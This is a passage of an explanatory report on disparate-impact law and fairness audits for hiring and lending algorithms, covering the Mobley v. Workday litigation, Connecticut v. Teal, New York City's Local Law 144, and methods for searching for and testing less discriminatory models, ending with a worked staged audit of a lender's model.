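- On May 29, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Workday says publicly that it tests its tools rigorously, but it would normally have to waive the privilege to rely on the results in court.
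- On June 22, Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed, even for people outside the state applying for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that she also kept a disability claim about "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment.
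- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of developments in the case.

The June ruling also makes the vendor's liability depend less on that of its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law Workday is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, so she did not decide whether it had merit.

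The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to bring class actions as well. Workday opposed them on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says that the data it produced contain no ages, and that most people in the collective have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. If Workday is right, the term "Workday's AI" may be too loose to identify a single practice.

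Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail anyway. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. A better test would be whether the gap in results between older and younger applicants is wider at employers that turned the features on. That would require applicants' ages or a substitute such as graduation year, which Lin suggested in 2025 for identifying members of the collective.

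Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether any Workday feature has a disparate impact.

### *Connecticut v. Teal*

Vendors often reply that their software only helps with an early step and that people make the final choice. Under *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a fair final result does not excuse a discriminatory step. Connecticut required employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors to pass a written test before it would consider them any further. These were the results:

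| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed the test | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The state answered that it had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones, so its "bottom line" showed no discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that defence five to four. Justice Brennan reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that someone the test excluded gains nothing from another person's promotion. The state could still win by showing that the test was job-related.

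An employer using a vendor's model therefore can't cure a skewed automated screen by interviewing more of the disadvantaged applicants who pass it. Trying to even out the numbers that way could also bring a disparate-treatment claim. Brennan's reasoning should apply across employers too, since a person whom the model unfairly rejects at one company doesn't benefit when it favours similar people at another.

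But *Teal* concerned a pass–fail barrier. Justice Powell noted in dissent that an employer might avoid the ruling by considering the test together with other factors in one overall decision. Many recruiters use scores in roughly that way, so it is less clear how *Teal* applies when a low score only makes an interview less likely.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City also examines individual steps in hiring. Since July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, for certain automated hiring and promotion tools, even if the tool only does the initial résumé screening. They must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its accompanying rules require impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the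 two. They don't require ratios for age or disability, both of which are at issue in *Mobley*.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's own examples, a "culture fit" tool has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on only 12 people. The employer would satisfy the law by publishing that figure, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

The audit also might not describe the employer that publishes it. An auditor can pool data from several employers, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed some data of its own or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution. In the two pooling examples above, both employers could publish 0.43 when neither has a disparity, or 0.99 when both do. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as making employers account for how these systems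 treat "the actual population of job seekers", but a pooled audit can't show this for any one employer.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. With the bell curves described earlier and groups of equal size, 55% of A and 45% of B would score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. The employer that interviews the top tenth of A could publish that figure even though the ratio of its interview rates is 0.63.

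*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that the audit, like any test based on selection rates, doesn't check whether a tool judges qualifications accurately.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways.

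Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Employers such as JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington published some identical figures for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably because the auditor reused the same analysis. Some auditors ran the calculations on randomly generated scores.

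Missing data were an even more common problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, its selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

In the city's main example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which is 0.84 times the rate for white applicants. Another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the study could fall below 0.8, but the figure drops to 28% if the applicants with missing data resemble the others.

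Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's agency found one violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations. The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that the agency struggled most when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits under the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

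### Local thresholds, separate versions or the strictest rule

A vendor could keep one score and let each deployer choose its own threshold. This is lawful in principle, as long as each deployer uses the same threshold for every group, and it lets a lender account for its own costs. But the impact ratio depends on the threshold, so someone has to check it at each site, and a small employer may have too few applicants for the check to be informative.

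The vendor could also recalibrate the score locally. After the recession, it could relabel A's high scores as 0.57, but if B's high scores were still accurate at 0.8, the correction would depend on group membership, which would invite a disparate-treatment claim. It would be safer to add a feature that explains the change, such as whether an applicant works in a declining industry. If the correction is the same for everyone and keeps applicants in the same order, it won't change who is in the top 100, so it can restore calibration without changing the disparity.

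Selling a separate version in each jurisdiction is a poor way for a vendor to limit strict rules to the places that impose them. *Mobley* suggests that California law applies to a vendor based in California even when the applicants live elsewhere. And if the version for a strict state has a smaller disparity and works just as well, a plaintiff in another state can point to it as a less discriminatory alternative that the vendor already sells. Separate versions make more sense for different kinds of work, because a score that predicts success in a shop may not predict it in a hospital.

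Applying the strictest rule everywhere is simpler, and it suits requirements that differ only in degree, such as how long to keep records or how much evidence of validity to collect. It fails when laws conflict, as they would if courts accepted the Justice Department's view that choosing a model for its smaller gap between groups is discrimination. A vendor also could not promise equal selection rates everywhere. The model that approves half of each group in one city approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other in another city, and the vendor could equalize the rates in both cities only by changing the model or how lenders use it.

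For most vendors, the best compromise is probably to choose one score for each kind of job or loan, after searching for less discriminatory alternatives, and to let deployers set and test thresholds locally. Vendors would need to give deployers enough information to run those tests, including which version they have and which applicants it scored. That information can be hard to reconstruct years later, as the dispute over who belongs in the *Mobley* collective shows.

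## How could an audit follow the law?

The bias audits that New York City requires cover only selection rates. A fuller audit could address the three questions of a disparate-impact claim in order: is there a disparity, can the company justify it, and was a better alternative available? Each fairness metric would be evidence on only one of these questions, so a model would not have to pass them all. In Europe, an audit would consider the second and third questions together.

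### What lenders already do

US lenders have worked in roughly this order for years. According to *The Fair Lending Model*, they start by rating each model's risk, and they do the deepest testing on models used to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Staff then review the model's inputs, and some companies keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, where yellow ones need more analysis and red ones are banned. Next, lenders measure disparities in the riskiest models and look for an alternative if a disparity exceeds the company's own threshold. A company that wants to launch a model despite a disparity often writes a memo for its regulator. The memo covers the model's variables and performance, the test results, and why the company adopted or rejected any alternatives it found.

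Interviewees said they did this work mainly because of examinations by regulators, who can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint. Lawsuits worried them less. In hiring, the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints, so employers have never had the same incentive. Lenders may be losing that incentive, since the CFPB has in effect stopped examining them for disparate impact.

The search for alternatives was often the weakest stage. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which the developer removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks. This can work for a model with ten inputs, but in a model with hundreds, the other inputs usually carry much of the same information, so removing one changes little.

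### What counts as a better alternative?

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* proposes defining a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

The definition refers to projected performance because hindsight makes it easy to build an alternative that beats any model on existing records. Testing on unused data would normally expose an alternative that does well only on those records, but in a lawsuit the plaintiff may have used all the data to build it.

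A judge would therefore have to consider whether the alternative is likely to work on new applicants. If both models come from the same training method, comparing their measured results is reasonable. But if the plaintiff's model is a huge neural network and the lender's is a simple regression, the network may have measured better by memorising the records. The court could also have both models score the next few hundred applicants. This would soon show the gaps in approval rates, but not who repays.

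When the data became available also matters. Suppose two models look equally good during development and the lender picks one at random. A year later, data on new applicants show that the other model would have had a smaller gap. The paper suggests judging the lender's past conduct by what it could have known before deployment, and using all the data to decide which model it should use from now on. That division would suit Title VII's usual remedies, which include back pay for past conduct and orders to change the practice in the future.

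The paper proves that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But it also proves that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the best. If the law ignores trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak excuse for not looking for a less discriminatory one.

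### When has a company searched enough?

Retraining a model with different random choices produces many models of similar accuracy, and the next one might always be fairer. Hays and colleagues treat this as a problem of when to stop:

1. Choose a training procedure that involves chance, and set an accuracy floor.
2. Estimate c, the cost of training one more model, and b, the benefit of removing one percentage point of disparity.
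3. Train a model, and discard it if it falls below the floor.
4. Measure its disparity on data not used to train it, and keep the least disparate model so far.
5. Stop when the expected gain from one more model is below c/b.

If retraining costs $2,000 and removing a percentage point of disparity is worth $100,000, the threshold is 0.02 points. The developer trains another model if it is expected to remove another 0.05 points, which is worth $5,000, but stops if it is expected to remove only 0.01 points, which is worth $1,000.

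The developer doesn't know the expected gain, but can calculate an upper limit on it. The gain is the chance that the next model is better, multiplied by the average size of the improvement if it is. After t models, the chance is at most

1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the risk of error the developer accepts, such as 5%. This limit holds after every model at once, so the developer can check it each time and stop whenever it is low enough. As for the size of the improvement, a disparity can't fall below zero, so no model can remove more than the whole remaining gap.

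If the best model so far has a 15-point gap, the limits are:

| Models trained | Chance that the next is better, at most | Expected gain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 6.6 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.15 points |
| 9,100 | 0.13% | 0.02 points |

Training 9,100 models at $2,000 each would cost about $18 million, but the developer values removing the whole gap at only $1.5 million. Cheaper training wouldn't help, because halving the cost of a model also halves the threshold, so the developer would have to train slightly more than twice as many.

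In practice the gains run out much sooner. For each type of model on their income, Alabama employment and New York mortgage data, the researchers drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each, so they could calculate the true gain from training more models. Disparity often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. By about 60 models, the true gain was down to hundredths of a point per model. A developer with a threshold of 0.02 points would have had good reason to stop then, but would not have known the true gain.

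Stronger assumptions shorten the search. If the developer can assume that models become rarer as their disparity falls, about 4,250 models are enough in our example. If it somehow knows that the procedure can't produce a gap below 14 points, about 450 are enough, but the search was largely meant to find that out. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the size of likely improvements from the models already trained. This gave slightly worse limits on these datasets because the estimate adds its own uncertainty.

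I think the certificate is more useful for a modest claim. A lender could report that it trained 60 models, that the improvements had flattened out, and that, with 95% confidence, the next model would be expected to reduce disparity by at most 1.7 points. An outsider can also infer how much the lender values reducing disparity from when it stops. If it stops when another $2,000 model would be expected to remove half a point, it is acting as if removing a full point were worth at most $4,000.

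The certificate covers only one training procedure applied to one set of data. If a lender's records leave out rent payments, retraining on them 9,000 times won't show what rent data could add. A hospital that trained a model to predict costs could get a certificate without training one to predict illness. The method also requires independent draws, so it doesn't cover a search in which each result guides the next attempt. The company sets the accuracy floor, which can rule out most alternatives before the search begins.

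### Tests that an outsider could run

Under Title VII, the plaintiff has to prove that a better alternative exists. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to look for one, because plaintiffs are badly placed to find it and defendants have little reason to try. Until courts or legislatures impose that duty, plaintiffs need their own methods for finding alternatives.

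If the outsider can get the data, a test from Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, is probably the most practical. It works as follows:

1. Split the records at random into two parts, for example halves.
2. Use the first part to build a candidate model by any method.
3. Use the second part to test whether the candidate is more accurate for each group and has a smaller disparity. All three improvements must be statistically significant.
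4. Repeat with new random splits, and take the median of the p-values. (A p-value is the chance of evidence at least this strong if there were no real improvement.)
5. At the 5% level, conclude that the original can be improved only if the median is below 0.025.

Repeating the test on many splits and using the median result makes it harder to manipulate. If one favourable split were enough, an analyst could keep trying, and 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one false success. To move the median, the analyst would need about half the splits to be favourable.

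Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, using records of 48,784 patients. They measured accuracy by how many chronic conditions the enrolled patients had the following year, and disparity by the difference between the Black and white averages. These are the averages over seven splits:

| | Hospital's algorithm | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions per enrolled Black patient | 6.54 | 7.60 |
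| Conditions per enrolled white patient | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Difference | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001. Further tests supported a 64% cut in the disparity with no loss of accuracy for either group. But when accuracy was measured by patients' costs, the tests could no longer show that accuracy and the disparity could improve together. An auditor therefore has to decide what the model is for before running the test. The disparity here is the difference in how sick each group's enrolled patients are, not a gap in selection rates.

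A failed test is hard to interpret because there may be no better model, or the analyst may have used a poor method to look for one. The test can also be stricter than the law. Our lender's rival model narrows the approval gap by a quarter and raises accuracy in group B from 80% to 80.6%, but it lowers accuracy in group A from 80% to 78.8%. It would fail unless the analyst allowed a small loss in A. The test permits this, but someone has to choose how large a loss to allow.

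A lender also can't know which refused applicants would have repaid. If none of the 400 people refused in group A would have repaid, the original model is correct for 88% of that group. If all of them would have, it is correct for only 48%. For group B, its accuracy could be anywhere from 32% to 92%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) offers two ways to deal with this. One is to look for an alternative model that is more accurate for both groups, with no larger disparity, whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose 50 approved borrowers in A and 10 in B share a warning sign, and 30 of those in A and 6 of those in B defaulted. Refusing people with that sign would make the model more accurate for both groups and cut the approval gap from 20 points to 16. This result doesn't depend on whether the applicants the lender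 refused would have repaid, but the improvement is disappointing because nobody in B gains a loan.

The other method estimates the missing outcomes from approved applicants with the same recorded data. This works only if every type of applicant had some chance of approval. Our lender refuses all low scorers, so it has no approved applicants to compare them with. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied either method to real data.

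### Estimating the frontier from small models

Many plaintiffs can't get the model or most of its training data, and couldn't afford to train a large model themselves. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that plaintiffs train small models and extrapolate from them to the contested model. A plaintiff would need a set of test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data its developer used.

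The plaintiff trains small models with different penalties on disparity, plots each one's prediction loss against its disparity, and traces the best achievable combinations. This gives the accuracy–disparity frontier for small models. In simplified form, the formula for the frontier is

loss = floor(model size, amount of data) + shape(disparity)

Larger models and more data lower the floor but don't change the shape of the frontier. The plaintiff can therefore fit the formula to small models and use it to predict the frontier at the contested model's size. If the contested model is well above that frontier, a less discriminatory model with the same loss should exist.

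The proof of this formula depends on several assumptions. In the simplest version, belonging to one group changes the log-odds of the outcome by a fixed amount, and the groups don't otherwise differ. The best model at each level of disparity must also fall short of perfect prediction by a constant amount.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records, in which the groups did differ in other ways. They varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The fitted curves followed the measured frontiers well, though imperfectly, and other sets of constants also fitted. They say as few as seven small models could be enough, but that number comes from the formula's seven unknown constants. Their experiment used 100 penalty settings, with three models trained for each.

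They call the method conservative because a plaintiff will rarely find the best small models, which makes the estimated frontier look worse than it is. That is true of the small models, but the extrapolation to a large one could be wrong in either direction. They also suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below the measured points, which would favour the plaintiff.

A defendant could also object that the formula measures disparity by average scores. For our lender's calibrated score, that gap is 12 points, while the gap in approvals is 20 points. The defendant could object, too, that the formula covers models that use group membership as an input, which a company may not be allowed to deploy. For now, such an estimate is probably more useful for persuading a judge to order the company to hand over its data than for winning the case.

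### Weighting the criteria by damages

The stopping rule needs a price for disparity, and courts already put prices on discrimination. Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison (2020), in *Legally grounded fairness objectives*, would use damages to decide how much each fairness criterion should count. For each criterion, lawyers estimate the probability that a court would prefer it and the damages owed to each person whose decision would have been different under it. The developer then minimises

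expected damages = Σ (probability of criterion × damages for decisions that differ from it)

On the COMPAS data, with illustrative costs in place of real awards, the method set separate cutoffs for Black and white defendants. This cut the gap in high-risk ratings from 23.6 percentage points to 2.9 and the gap in false-positive rates from 16.2 points to 3.3. However, the gap in the ratings' reliability grew from 6.2 points to 15.4, and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.7%.

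The same thing would happen to our lender. Suppose its lawyers give equal approval rates a 70% chance, predictive parity 20% and equalized odds 10%, with damages of $5,000 per person:

| Policy | Differs from equal approval rates | From predictive parity | From equalized odds | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 people | 0 | 138 people | $769,000 |
| Swap 100 in each group | 0 | 200 people | 62 people | $231,000 |

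The swap comes out better under the formula because the formula omits the disparate-treatment claims that 100 refused applicants in A could then bring. Damages are also a poor measure of harm. If they consist mostly of back pay, wrongly rejecting someone for a low-paid job would count for less than wrongly rejecting someone for a well-paid one. And courts don't pick a fairness criterion and compensate everyone whose result would have changed under it. But Holden-Sim and colleagues are right that a developer who trades criteria against each other is already weighting them, and that it is better to state the weights openly.

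### Who chooses the measures and holds the records?

All these methods involve important choices, which the company makes in an internal audit. One institution in *The Fair Lending Model* compared each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and considered the fair-lending risk low if the model didn't widen the difference between groups. Our lender's model easily passes that test because its scores match the base rates. Other companies justify a disparity by pointing out that everyone in the industry uses the same inputs.

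Companies also decide how much performance they will give up for fairness, and some accept no loss. An interviewee pointed out that a company may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. If that loss is too small to matter to the business, it is hard to see why a similar loss should rule out a fairer model. An auditor could ask the company to use the same tolerance in both cases, and to commit to its measures before anyone sees the results.

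Missing demographic data are harder to fix. Lenders often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a surname with an address. In a simple example, 40% of people with the applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. A member of B is three times as likely as a member of A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to B are then (0.4 × 3) to (0.6 × 1), or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

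Mistakes in these estimates can hide a disparity. If the lender put a random 10% of each group in the wrong group, the approval rates would appear to be 58% and 42%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. Real mistakes depend on where people live, so they aren't random and could also exaggerate the gap. No comparable method exists for most other traits. An engineer said that companies often test only for race and sex, although the law protects several other groups.

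Companies also worry that an audit will produce evidence against them. One interviewee, a lawyer, said that testing without a legal duty to test can add legal risk, and the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have already asked for Workday's test results. A thorough search leaves a list of the fairer models a company rejected, and the company would have no such damaging results to hand over if it had never tested.

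That list can be misleading. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, researchers repeatedly trained up to 100 models, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data and checked it on another. On income data, the chosen model was also the least disparate of 100 on the second set in 30% to 73% of searches, depending on the method. On a small credit dataset, this happened in only about 1% of searches, no better than picking at random. A company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and the paper warns against punishing companies for that. A court can reasonably ask instead what the company knew when it chose.

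Many lenders fear disparate-treatment claims, so they don't let the people who build a model see the results of its disparity tests. The developers learn that they must change the model but not what is wrong with it. One institution gives its developers an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can use it, to keep them from working out applicants' race through repeated tries. These precautions make it harder to find a good alternative model, and no court has said that they are necessary.

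### A staged audit of the lender's model

Suppose the loans are mortgages, so the Fair Housing Act applies and most applicants have been asked their race. The lender could audit its original model in six stages:

| Stage | Result | What the lender records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | The lender will accept up to 2% less profit for a smaller gap | The date, the laws that apply, the groups and measures, the tolerance, and the costs behind the stopping rule |
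| 2. Disparity | Approval rates of 60% and 40%; impact ratio 0.67; z = 8.9 | The same figures by sex and for combinations of traits, and how many applicants have no recorded group |
| 3. Justification | 80% of approved borrowers repay in each group; the average high scorer earns $300 | Why repayment is the right label, the reason for the threshold, error rates, and what is known about refused applicants |
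| 4. Search | A rival model has a 15-point gap and earns 1% less | Every model tried, its results on data kept for testing, and why the search stopped |
| 5. Decision | The lender adopts the rival | Who decided and why, and which applicants gain or lose |
| 6. Monitoring | Unknown until the model is in use | The model version, the threshold, and approvals and repayments by group and location |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap found in the second stage (z = 8.9), so the lender has to continue. It could have gone straight to monitoring if the gap had been small and chance could have explained it.

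The third stage is incomplete because the lender has never approved a low scorer and can't be sure that low scorers are bad risks. It could approve 50 of them at random. If 20% repay, as the score predicts, the lender would lose about $15,000 and could estimate their repayment rate to within 11 percentage points. But about 40 people would default on their mortgages, which is a serious harm to cause for the sake of an estimate. The lender should first ask a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other companies.

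In the fourth stage, the lender should try new data and labels first, then retrain the best result. The rival relies on information that the original score leaves out, so the lender could not have found it by retraining the original. Sixty retrainings at $2,000 each would cost $120,000, while the lender values the 5-point reduction at $500,000.

The lender then compares the two models on new applicants. If their decisions differ for 10% of them, a test on 1,000 applicants from each group would measure the 5-point reduction to within about 2.8 points. That is precise enough to show an improvement, but not to confirm that it is exactly 5 points.

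The lender needs to word its decision carefully because the Justice Department takes a broad view of disparate treatment. It can truthfully write that the rival model doesn't use an applicant's race, applies one threshold to everyone, and identifies 18 more good borrowers in group B. It should also record that the model identifies 16 fewer in group A and earns $3,000 less profit, because a memo that left out these losses would look bad in court.

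The lender can use monitoring to decide which stage to return to. If the approval gap widens while borrowers in both groups repay as predicted, the mix of applicants has probably changed, and the lender should look for alternatives again. If approved borrowers in A start to default more often than those in B, the same score no longer corresponds to the same risk of default in both groups, and the lender has to reconsider its justification first.
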